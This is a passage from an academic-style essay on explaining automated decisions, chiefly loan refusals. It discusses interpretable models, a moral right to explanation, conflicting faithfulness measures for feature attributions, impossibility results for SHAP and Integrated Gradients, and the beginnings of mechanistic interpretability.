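Rudin would remove the need for a separate explanation by letting people read the decision rule itself. The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate. Rudin replies that there is often no significant difference in accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age and criminal record. Also, if very many models fit a set of data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Developers therefore have a good reason to look for a simple model, though they may not find one.

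Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. Simple models also make mistakes easier to catch. Rudin notes that typing errors in COMPAS's many inputs have sometimes determined bail decisions. A defendant could check a rule based on age and past crimes in a minute.

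Simple models can still mislead, as Haufe and colleagues showed with their example of a feature that only cancels noise. Rudin can partly answer this by distinguishing between understanding how a model works and understanding how the world works. A refused applicant needs only the first, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs the second as well.

A simple model also doesn't help customers who never see it. According to Górski, banks already tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, but use this simplicity mainly to improve the models. Rudin's proposal would therefore have to include a duty to disclose the rule.

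### The moral case for a right to explanation

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a teacher evaluation system, and used its results to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complicated and proprietary, and dismissed teachers could not find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Even if tests had shown that the model was accurate on average, and officials had found a plausible justification for each dismissal, the teachers would not have known what to dispute or what to do differently in their next jobs.

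In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases a right to explanation on this need, which Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to influence an institution's rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. People need it most when an institution has power over them and they cannot realistically avoid it. On Vredenburgh's account, a right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject, so the need alone does not establish one.

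Vredenburgh defends two kinds of explanation, both unlike the output of most explanation software. The first states the rule behind a decision and the main reasons why the rule, or its use in this case, is appropriate. People need this to object to a bad rule or to show that somebody has misapplied a good one. The second combines the rule with general facts about causes, such as what helps people repay their loans, so that an applicant can plan. Because the first kind includes a justification, Vredenburgh and the advocates of justification are closer than they appear. The main difference is that Vredenburgh requires the institution to disclose its rule.

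The Australian government's automated search for welfare overpayments shows how useful it can be to know the rule a system follows. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. If a seasonal worker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half, the system would record an income of $1,000 in every fortnight and might calculate that she owed money. Anyone with irregular earnings who is told this rule can see the mistake without studying the code. A justification such as "your income was too high for the benefits you received" would have hidden it. Outcome tests would have exposed it only after someone had worked out what people owed.

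Vredenburgh also argues that evidence of unfair treatment is not enough without an explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people with the same evidence would not have realised its significance, and would have needed to hear why the employers thought the test was relevant. That is plausible, but Behm differed from most people in having a lawyer in the family, so the case supports access to expert help at least as strongly as it supports access to explanations. Vredenburgh's own proposal includes free experts who could provide the explanations.

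Tailoring an explanation to each person would also be very expensive, and few people could use a highly detailed one. Vredenburgh therefore asks only for a high-level description of the rule, which may be approximately true of a complicated model. A regulator would still have to decide how rough the approximation can be.

Jongepier and Keymolen (2022), in *Explanation and Agency*, defend an even broader right to an explanation, covering any choice that significantly affects people and that they do not understand, whether or not a computer was involved. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Requiring reasons that others can verify may also worsen decisions whose criteria people discover only as they go along, as when a panel chooses among very different job candidates. This objection applies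 less to lenders, who usually know in advance what they are trying to predict.

Explanations can also give institutions more power over people, as Pamuk points out. Suppose a child-protection agency tells parents that they could keep their child if they moved house or stopped drinking. They would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. A counterfactual like this tells them how to satisfy the system without giving them grounds to challenge it. Vredenburgh's requirement to give the rule and the reasons for it is a good answer to this problem, but an agency that supplied only counterfactuals would not meet that requirement.

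### Checking a justification

If a regulator asked only for justifications, it would need a way to check them. Sometimes it could do this without knowing anything about the model. For example, a doctor can decide from a patient's notes that a treatment was right, whatever prompted it. But people often want to know whether the decision-maker acted for a legitimate reason, and a claim of discrimination may depend on that.

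Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that an explanation meant to justify a decision must cite factors that were actually at work. To pass this test, the stated reasons should let us predict, much better than chance, how the system would respond to other inputs, including new ones. This requires far less than a full account of the model, just as a town council that bans tall buildings can record the two or three considerations that persuaded most of its members without scanning their brains. Zerilli suggests that explanations of automated decisions should predict at least as well as the reasons people give for their own decisions, but admits that it may be impossible to measure how well people's reasons predict.

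Suppose a lender says it refused an applicant because her credit score was 680 and its minimum is 700. An auditor can check this without access to the model. The auditor can confirm the score from her file, but needs the lender's decisions about other people to find out whether it holds everyone to the same minimum. Those decisions might show, for example, that it approved men with scores of 670.

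The records can still be misleading. Suppose the stated minimum score is 700 but the model requires 710 from one ethnic group, and nobody from that group with a score between 700 and 710 has applied yet. Every past decision fits the stated minimum, and an auditor could discover the difference only by running the model on invented applicants. Defenders of justification argue that the lending in a case like this was fair, because the bank employee who made the decisions held everyone to the stated minimum. That is reasonable if the employee would overrule the model when someone from that group applied with a score of 705. But if the process is fully automated, or employees nearly always accept the model's recommendation, nobody has enforced the stated minimum.

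An auditor can therefore check this justification without looking inside the model, but still needs to know how the model behaves. If the tests confirm that the model applies a minimum score of 700 to everyone, the lender's statement also meets Woodward's definition of an explanation, because the lender has correctly identified which scores would have led to a different decision. A justification that passes this check is an explanation that also includes supporting reasons.

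### Whether the alternatives are better defined

A regulator that asks for justifications must still define what counts as one. Górski wants a convincing account of the facts and the law, but a false account can also convince people. Pamuk thinks the standards for judging government systems should come from political debate, because existing law does not settle which distributions of benefits and burdens are fair. That suits a democracy, but an agency could not tell beforehand which systems would comply. Even a sensible standard may leave a lot of discretion. Minimum credit scores of 660 and 720 could both be reasonable, depending on how much risk a lender wants to take, so a lender that switched between them could justify almost any decision about applicants who score between the two.

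Outcome tests depend on a definition of discrimination. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of possible harm to children to investigate. Pamuk reports that the tool's designers found reduced racial bias and an evaluation the county commissioned found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, but smaller disparities in staff decisions because staff mistrusted its recommendations. Another critic said that the tool discriminated against the poor. Some of these findings may be compatible, since the predictions can be biased even if the decisions staff make with them are not.

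Better data will not always settle such disputes. Suppose a lender assesses 100 people from each of two groups, and we somehow know who would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would default | 45 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| People refused | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Refused people who would have defaulted | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Approved people who default | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
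| People who would have repaid but were refused | 10 of 55 (18%) | 4 of 76 (5%) |

The lender can say that its decisions mean the same thing in both groups, since in each group 80% of the people it refused would have defaulted and 10% of those it approved did. Good customers in group A can reply that they were more than three times as likely to be refused as good customers in group B. As long as the groups default at different rates and some refusals are mistaken, a lender that equalises the 80% and 10% figures cannot also equalise the refusal rate for good customers in the last row, so someone has to decide which comparison matters.

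Once a regulator has chosen which percentage to measure, two auditors with the same data will get the same result. Exact Shapley values are just as definite once somebody has fixed the reference profile. The advantage of the percentage is that its meaning is clear, so people can sensibly argue about whether it is the right one.

"Interpretable" is no easier to define. Zerilli distinguishes models that a person can take in all at once from those they can only inspect piece by piece. Random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, belong to the second group on this account, but other writers call them black boxes. A regulator could limit the number of features or rules in a model, and an auditor could check this in minutes. But a lender could meet a limit of ten features even if one were an opaque credit score from another company.

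## Whether there is one fact about a model that a faithful explanation must match

Whatever explanation a regulator requires from a lender, it will need to check that what the lender says about its model is true. Developers, auditors and refused applicants also need explanations to be faithful to the model in this sense. If faithfulness meant matching a single fact about the model, one test could serve everybody, and an explanation's purpose would affect only things like its length and wording. If there is no single fact to match, an explanation could pass one auditor's test and fail another's without either auditor having made a mistake.

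### Three measures and one denial

Most tests of faithfulness change the input and measure how the model's score changes. Let *x* be the applicant's file and *s(x)* the score that supports the decision, such as the probability of denial. Some tests apply to attributions and others to rationales, which select a set of features without assigning them numbers.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats an attribution *φ* as a set of predictions:

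$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here *I* is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input. The attribution predicts that the score will fall by *φ*ᵀ*I*, the sum of each feature's attribution times the change in that feature. The term in square brackets is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared error of the predictions, so lower is better.

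DeYoung and colleagues published two measures for rationales in 2020:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \mathrm{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

The first, sufficiency, is how far the score falls when a tester removes every feature outside the rationale *R*. A smaller fall is better, because it means the rationale was enough to support the decision. The second, comprehensiveness, is how far the score falls when the tester removes the rationale instead. A larger fall is better, because it means the decision depended on the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues designed both for models that read text, where a tester can delete words. A tester can't delete an applicant's income, so for a loan "removing" a feature has to mean giving it the reference profile's value.

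The applicant in the earlier example has a low income and a missed payment, and the lender denies anyone with either fault. The score is 1 for denial and 0 for approval. Suppose the lender's rationale is "low income". The lender still denies credit when only the low income is kept, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible result. It also denies credit when the low income is removed, because the missed payment remains, so the same rationale has a comprehensiveness of 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible result.

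| Rationale | "Or" rule: sufficiency | "Or" rule: comprehensiveness | "And" rule: sufficiency | "And" rule: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0 (best) | 0 (worst) | 1 (worst) | 1 (best) |
| Both faults | 0 (best) | 1 (best) | 0 (best) | 1 (best) |
| Postcode | 1 (worst) | 0 (worst) | 1 (worst) | 0 (worst) |
| All three features | 0 (best) | 1 (best) | 0 (best) | 1 (best) |

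An auditor might try to avoid the conflict by requiring good results on both measures. That would rule out the postcode and accept the pair of faults, which seems right. But it would also accept a list of every feature in the file, so the auditor would also have to limit length. And a rationale naming both faults scores perfectly under either rule, so the applicant still couldn't tell whether fixing one fault would be enough.

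Infidelity also depends on which changes the tester tries, and until somebody chooses them it does not pick out one fact about the lender's rule. Suppose each fault counts as 1 and its absence as 0, and the tester resets one feature at a time, picked at random. Under the "or" rule no single reset changes the decision, so the ideal attribution is zero for every feature. The Shapley values of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 have an infidelity of 1/6. If the tester instead always resets both faults together, the score falls by 1. The Shapley values of the two faults add up to exactly 1, so their infidelity is 0, while the row of zeros has an infidelity of 1.

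### When the measures reverse the order

Two measures can give different numbers and still rank explanations in the same order, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit rank days by warmth in the same order. Shanklin and colleagues therefore compare rankings. They call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the measures rank two explanations in opposite orders.

No two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-equivalent. The proof is a single example with four features and a score of 20 for the actual input. The rationale for each attribution below is its two highest-rated features, and infidelity is computed by resetting one feature at a time.

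| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure ranks a different attribution first. The first attribution gives the exact drop in score from removing each feature individually, but its top two features alone produce only one of the 20 points. The model isn't unusual, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

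Reversals can also arise under a realistic lending rule. Suppose a lender denies credit to anyone who has a low income and heavy debts, or who has missed a payment and has a short credit history. An applicant has all four faults. One possible notice says "low income and heavy debts", and another says "low income and a missed payment". The first pair guarantees denial, so the first notice shows that the lender followed its rule, and it scores better on sufficiency. It scores zero on comprehensiveness, because without those two faults the applicant would still be denied for the missed payment and short credit history. The second pair would not have led to denial on its own, but fixing both faults would get the applicant approved, so the second notice scores better on comprehensiveness and gives the applicant something to work on.

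### Eight measures in one form

To find out where such measures part company, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite them in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

$$\mathrm{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\,[\,\ell(\omega;s)\,]$$

Each comparison *ω* sets the actual input against an altered one, and the distribution *ν* determines which comparisons to make. The assessment *ℓ* determines what kind of response from the model counts in favour of the explanation *e*. The aggregation 𝒜 combines the assessments into one number, usually by averaging. Together, *ν*, *ℓ* and 𝒜 make up a specification, *Σ*.

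Sufficiency, for instance, measures how little the model's score drops when the full input is reduced to the rationale. This is a single comparison, so it needs no averaging. Infidelity is the mean of the negative squared error over many random comparisons.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this way, preserving the order in which each ranks explanations. The eight fall into three groups.

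| Group | Measure | What the tester changes | What counts in the explanation's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Random amounts of any features | The attribution predicts the change in score |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features of a fixed size | Sets with larger total attributions produce larger falls |
| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | The rationale | The score falls |
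| Dependence | Area over the perturbation curve | The top features, in growing sets | The score falls quickly |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | The top features, by adding noise | The score moves in either direction |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Everything except the rationale | The score stays high |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion curve | Starts from a blurred input and restores the top features first | The score recovers quickly |
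| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features | The features outside the top set, by adding noise | The score stays put |

Even measures in the same group can differ in substance. Suppose an explanation names income as a reason for denying an application, but altering the applicant's income makes denial more likely. Under the prediction gap, this result counts in favour of the explanation because the score changed, but under the area over the perturbation curve it counts against the explanation because the score for denial rose when it should have fallen.

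### One requirement, left incomplete

Shanklin and colleagues place the dispute over faithfulness at the level of specification, rather than concept or measure. The formulas define different quantities, so the dispute can't be just a matter of error in measuring an agreed one. In the loan example, anyone can compute sufficiency and comprehensiveness exactly, and they still conflict.

Shanklin and colleagues also argue that the eight measures don't express rival concepts of faithfulness, because all eight judge an explanation by the scores that the model gives to the actual input and to altered ones. This argument is weaker than it looks, because their scheme includes only measures that rely on those scores. They mention a possible rival concept, that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it, but a test based on this concept could not have appeared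 in the table. They also leave out tests that retrain the model without the supposedly important features, because retraining changes the model itself.

Their other argument doesn't depend on which measures they picked. Only a claim can be accurate, and a rationale or an attribution doesn't specify a claim. "Low income" may mean that the denial depended on the applicant's income, which is false for our applicant because her missed payment would have led to denial anyway. Or it may mean that her low income was enough for denial, which is true. Once the lender specifies which it means, the rationale is either right or wrong, and comprehensiveness tests the first claim while sufficiency tests the second.

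This is persuasive, and it makes the example no longer seem paradoxical. It also means someone must first decide what an explanation claims. To do this, Shanklin and colleagues look at the explanation's form, the rules governing it and its purpose, and they try this approach on the notices that US lenders send to applicants they refuse.

### An earlier diagnosis

Two papers from 2020 had already reached part of this conclusion, for models that read text. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature. What they found were three assumptions behind the existing tests, which they set out without endorsing:

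- two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way;
- a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar;
- some parts of the input matter more than others, and the parts contribute independently.

The lender's rule alone casts doubt on all three. Two programs could make identical decisions by different steps, one checking income first and the other checking payments first. Suppose also that the income threshold is £45,000 and that two people with missed payments earn £44,900 and £45,100. Their files are almost the same and the lender denies both, but the first has two sufficient reasons for denial and the second has only one, so correct explanations of the two decisions differ sharply. Income and payments also never contribute independently under this rule, since each affects the decision only if the applicant passes the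 test on the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg also thought that researchers were wasting effort proving one method after another unfaithful. An explanation leaves out some of what the model does, so a determined critic will always find an input where it goes wrong. They asked for degrees of faithfulness instead, so that people could say when an explanation is faithful enough to use. That is sensible, but it requires an agreed way to measure faithfulness, and the measures above rank the same explanations differently.

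The second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". It examined systems with two parts, a selector that highlights some words of a text and a predictor that sees only those words. Researchers had counted the highlights as faithful because the predictor had no other input. But the selector might make the decision itself and pass it on in code, for instance by highlighting the start of the text for one answer and the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether such a code was possible by training a separate model to guess the system's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. For one system that judged film reviews, this model guessed correctly 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. The positions therefore carried information about the answer,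 though this doesn't prove that the predictor used them.

The paper lists eight claims that people might read into a highlight, including that the words support the decision, that they are sufficient for it, and that they contain all the information behind it. Jacovi and Goldberg propose making the system guarantee a definite claim. The model first decides from the full text, a selector then picks some words, and the system checks that the model reaches the same decision from those words alone. The highlight is then evidence for the decision but isn't presented as all of the evidence.

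This procedure would approve "low income" as an explanation for our applicant. Whether that is good enough depends on how she understands it, and she would probably take it to be what she needs to fix. Jacovi and Goldberg want the claim to match what the reader expects, so by their standard the lender should either name both faults or add that her low income was only one of two sufficient reasons.

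### How often methods disagree in practice

The conflicts so far have come from small invented cases. The main study of how often real explanation methods conflict is almost five years old. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

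Krishna and colleagues then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. For one dataset, which described defendants by seven features, they trained a neural network to predict the defendants' COMPAS risk scores. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP, which worked with whole regions of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which worked with single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001, or almost no relation.

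Much of this disagreement looks less like error given that the methods compute different things. The Gradient method measures how steeply the score rises with each feature, and Gradient × Input multiplies that slope by the feature's value. Suppose a score is 2*a* + *b*, and a person has *a* = 1 and *b* = 5. Gradient ranks *a* higher because the slopes are 2 and 1, while Gradient × Input ranks *b* higher because the products are 2 and 5. Both rankings are correct for this model, which is simple enough to understand from its formula.

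On the defendants' data, Gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over slightly altered copies of the input. Gradient × Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes along a path from the reference profile. For a weighted sum with a reference of zero, these two methods give the same products. The strong disagreements among the four methods were between the two pairs, as we would expect if each pair measured something different. The near-zero correlation on photographs also fits this explanation, but the split was less clear on the news articles, so it can't fully account for the disagreements.

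*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that disagreement between methods is informative only when they share choices such as the baseline and the way of altering the input. Otherwise they compute different quantities, and agreement would be surprising. Practitioners don't seem to reason this way. In a separate part of the study by Krishna and colleagues, people saw pairs of conflicting explanations, and 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as sticking with a favourite method, or showed no idea how to choose.

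An explanation can change because the question has changed or because the method is noisy, and a recent experiment separates the two. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced exact values of one feature, such as age, with coarse bands without changing the classifier. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in 45–94% of cases, depending on the set-up, the SHAP values changed a great deal while the prediction stayed the same. The paper proves that, for SHAP, using bands is exactly the same as explaining the original model at a rounded input against rounded reference data, so the analyst had in effect asked about a slightly different person. By contrast, LIME's attribution for the feature changed no more in four of six set-ups than it did when the researchers simply reran LIME.

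There is also evidence that measures of faithfulness conflict less than the invented cases suggest. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 explanation methods to models that read documents and scored the results by 17 measures. Five measures of faithfulness, including sufficiency and the area over the perturbation curve, ranked the methods in much the same order. The infidelity measure agreed with none of the others, apparently because it gave almost every method the same score.

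This is the best evidence for a single underlying fact, but it has two weaknesses. First, it concerns the ranking of whole methods over many documents, and reversals on individual decisions could cancel out in such averages. Second, the measures are similar, since they all remove parts of the input and record how the score changes. Occlusion, the overall winner, works the same way, so it had an advantage.

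*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that agreement between two explanation methods cannot establish that either is faithful. Both methods can make the same mistake, and developers can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training a model so that different explanation methods agree about it more, and the developer can adjust how much disagreement remains.

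Counterfactual explanations also vary. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, reports that even very similar methods suggest changes to different features, and that criteria for a good counterfactual, such as making a small change and making a realistic one, can conflict. But running the model once still shows whether a given counterfactual is true. The criteria help choose among true counterfactuals, and that choice is mostly about usefulness.

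### What good properties do not guarantee

Shapley values owe much of their appeal to the properties that single them out. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that two of these properties guarantee much less than people assume. The first is completeness. If *Φ*ⱼ is the attribution of feature *j* and *μ* is the reference data, called the baseline, then

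$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

so the attributions add up to the difference between this person's output and the average output over the baseline. The second is linearity. If the model merely adds up a separate function of each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function:

$$f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)\;\Rightarrow\;\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=\Phi(f_j,\mu_j,x_j)$$

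SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, so in an additive model like this, a feature's attribution is its function's output at the person's value minus the function's average output over the baseline. The function's shape near the person's value does not affect the attribution.

Suppose, for example, that a model has one feature and computes *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*), with a baseline of 0 and a person's value of 1. The output is 0 at both points, so completeness requires an attribution of 0. But the slope at 1 is −1, so a small change in the feature would change the output. The attribution could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that the feature doesn't matter here.

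| Model | Attribution at *x* = 1 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*(*x*) = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*) | 0 | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| *f*(*x*) = −*x*(1 − *x*) | 0 | −0.09 | 0.11 |

All three models have the same attribution, but if *x* were income and the output a score for approval, earning a little more would leave the score unchanged under the first model, lower it under the second and raise it under the third.

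The theorem generalises this by treating the reader as somebody conducting a statistical test. Say that an applicant wants to know whether a small rise in income would raise her score or lower it. She sees only the attribution and may use any rule she likes to decide, including one that involves tossing a coin. Her specificity is the probability that she correctly sticks with "raise", taken for the least favourable model in which that is true. Her sensitivity is the probability that she correctly switches to "lower", again for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading it,

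$$\mathrm{Specificity}\le 1-\mathrm{Sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gives 1/2 for each and so already reaches this limit. The attribution cannot improve on it.

The result needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around the person's value, with some of the baseline lying outside that neighbourhood. The second is that the family of possible models is flexible enough to take the shapes in question near the person and to bend elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are this flexible, but linear models are not, and these attributions give the right answer for linear models.

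The proof works like the example. For any behaviour near the person and any attribution value, one can change the function farther away until its average over the baseline produces that value. A model that rises near the person and one that falls there can therefore receive the same attribution, and no way of interpreting the attribution can distinguish them.

Later papers have misreported the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes a similar claim. SHAP and other methods have both properties, but these properties don't show how the model behaves on inputs close to the person's.

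Caraker and colleagues proved another impossibility result, which they checked by computer. When two features are closely correlated, no ranking of features can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. This instability is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn from a single model what causes defaults in general. It is less of a problem for faithfulness, because a faithful explanation should change if retraining has changed the model.

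### From the worst case to real models

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns the worst-case model, and a lender's actual model may be much better behaved. They answer this objection in two ways. The first is a calculation for the simple models *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a bell curve. For a person at *x* = 1 and a suitable baseline, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in between a quarter and a half of cases.

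The second is a set of experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and shellfish, and three were collections of small images. The researchers trained ten neural networks on each dataset. They then tried to use attributions to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output and, as a separate task, whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They found the right answers by altering the feature within 10% of its range and running the model.

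SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The results for Integrated Gradients also depended on the choice of baseline, and the researchers had no way to know in advance which baseline would work.

Both tasks concern small changes, which suits methods that use only inputs close to the person's own. SHAP is meant to explain why this person's output differs from the reference cases, and the experiments don't show that it does this badly. They do show that people shouldn't use it to decide what a refused applicant ought to change, as some researchers have done with such attributions. In the first task, getting the right answer took 20 runs of the model for each feature. The SHAP estimate used 500 groups of features and 100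 reference cases and was still close to useless for that task.

Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend settling on an exact question and then putting it to the model directly. For example, to learn whether a model responds to a feature at all, one can try random values and see whether the output moves. Suppose that the output can't change faster than some rate *L*, that the feature may vary over a range *δ*, and that only changes of at least *ε* matter. Then *n* runs never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real response with a probability of at least

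$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With *L* = 1, a range of 5% and a threshold of 1%, the fraction is 0.4, and five runs give a 92% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features might act together. For ten features, a response could occur in as little as 0.4¹⁰ of the combinations, about one in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues put the number of runs at roughly 20,000. An auditor with access to the model can easily do that many, but an applicant without access can't. The guarantee applies only to the score behind a lender's decision, because the final yes or no jumps instead of changing gradually.

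### Which views gain

The evidence best supports defining explanation separately for each purpose. Three reasonable measures can each rank a different explanation of the same output highest, and a method with attractive general properties can fail at a task people care about. In both cases the remedy was to specify what the explanation is meant to show, which depends on its intended use.

A general theory of explanation is still useful. Every measure in the table checks a claim about what the model would do if the input were different, which is what Woodward's account requires of an explanation. The different purposes can therefore share one idea of truth while differing in which truths about the model they require. The results also give some support to people who want regulators to ask for something other than explanations, since an auditor who can run the model may not need an explanation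 method at all. They are more of a warning for the legal view, because a court that asks whether a lender's letter is accurate will first have to decide whether "low income" means that the low income alone was enough for refusal or that a higher income would have changed the result.

A single counterexample proves that sufficiency and comprehensiveness are different measures, but an experiment could still show that they rarely conflict where it matters. Researchers would need to take a large number of real credit refusals, compute both measures for the lender's stated reasons and for the alternatives, and count how often the measures rank them in opposite orders. If this hardly ever happened, a regulator could use either measure with little loss. But such reversals should be common if applicants often have several faults that are each enough for refusal, and the regulator would then have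 to choose between the measures.

The other way to argue for a single fact would be to look for it in how the model computes its responses. All of these measures use only the model's inputs and scores, so they cannot distinguish two programs that give the same scores but check income and payments in a different order.

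## Whether a model's internal workings or written reasoning settle why it decided

Anyone who reads the source code can tell those two programs apart, because one line checks income and another checks payments. A neural network is much harder to read. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up numbers from the previous layer, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result called its activation. Developers can look up every weight and activation exactly, but they can't tell from millions of sums what the network is working out. Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easy to read but may not accurately record what produced the answer.

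### Reading a network from the inside

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe a network's internal calculations as an algorithm that people can follow. In an image classifier, for example, researchers found neurons that responded to windows, wheels and car bodies, and others that combined these to detect cars. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers usually look for circuits, groups of internal components that produce a behaviour together. To test a proposed circuit, they switch off some of its neurons, or overwrite their activations with values from another input, and see whether the output changes as expected.

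*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes an example from Goodfire, an interpretability company. A language model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. The experiment shows that the 18 neurons mattered, but not that the answer needed all of them or that removing a different group couldn't have had the same effect.

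In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network has an internal structure that explanations can describe correctly or incorrectly. They reason that a network that does well on new cases must have picked up regularities from its training data, and they call the ideal account of the resulting structure the "ur-explanation". A proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer match the network's activations. This is stricter than matching the network's outputs. For example, two loan programs that always reach the same decision but check income and payments in a different order would not count as faithful explanations of each other.

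They also set four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation:

- It is about the model itself, not the software around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the model. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails this condition.
- It goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" names something real but gives no steps.
- It makes predictions that a test could refute.

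A list of Shapley values fails the third condition because it gives no steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the conditions only to mark out one kind of research, and they don't regard other kinds of explanation as worthless.

They also believe that the ur-explanation is unique, and borrow their argument from the philosophy of science. It would be a miracle if a badly wrong scientific theory predicted new observations extremely well. Likewise, an explanation that correctly predicts a network's activations layer after layer, and holds up when researchers intervene, is probably close to the truth. This is a good reason to trust a successful explanation, but it doesn't rule out two different explanations both succeeding.

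One account of a decision that nobody could dispute is the complete record of every calculation the network performed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this record amounts to a proof that the network gives that output for that input. But the record is far too long to help anyone unless it is summarised, and they accept that the best summary depends on how much precision the reader needs and how the reader measures it. The definition of faithfulness therefore has the same gap as the measures for attributions, because someone must still decide how close a match is required.

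### Two mechanisms for one task

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from a case in which two studies of the same task proposed incompatible mechanisms. The network received two shuffles of five objects and had to name which of the 120 possible shuffles gives the same result as performing the two in sequence.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that such networks turn each shuffle into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiply the two matrices and convert the product back into a shuffle. In 2024 Stander and colleagues proposed a simpler account, in which a neuron might test whether the combined shuffle moves a particular object to a particular place, and the network adds up the evidence from many such tests.

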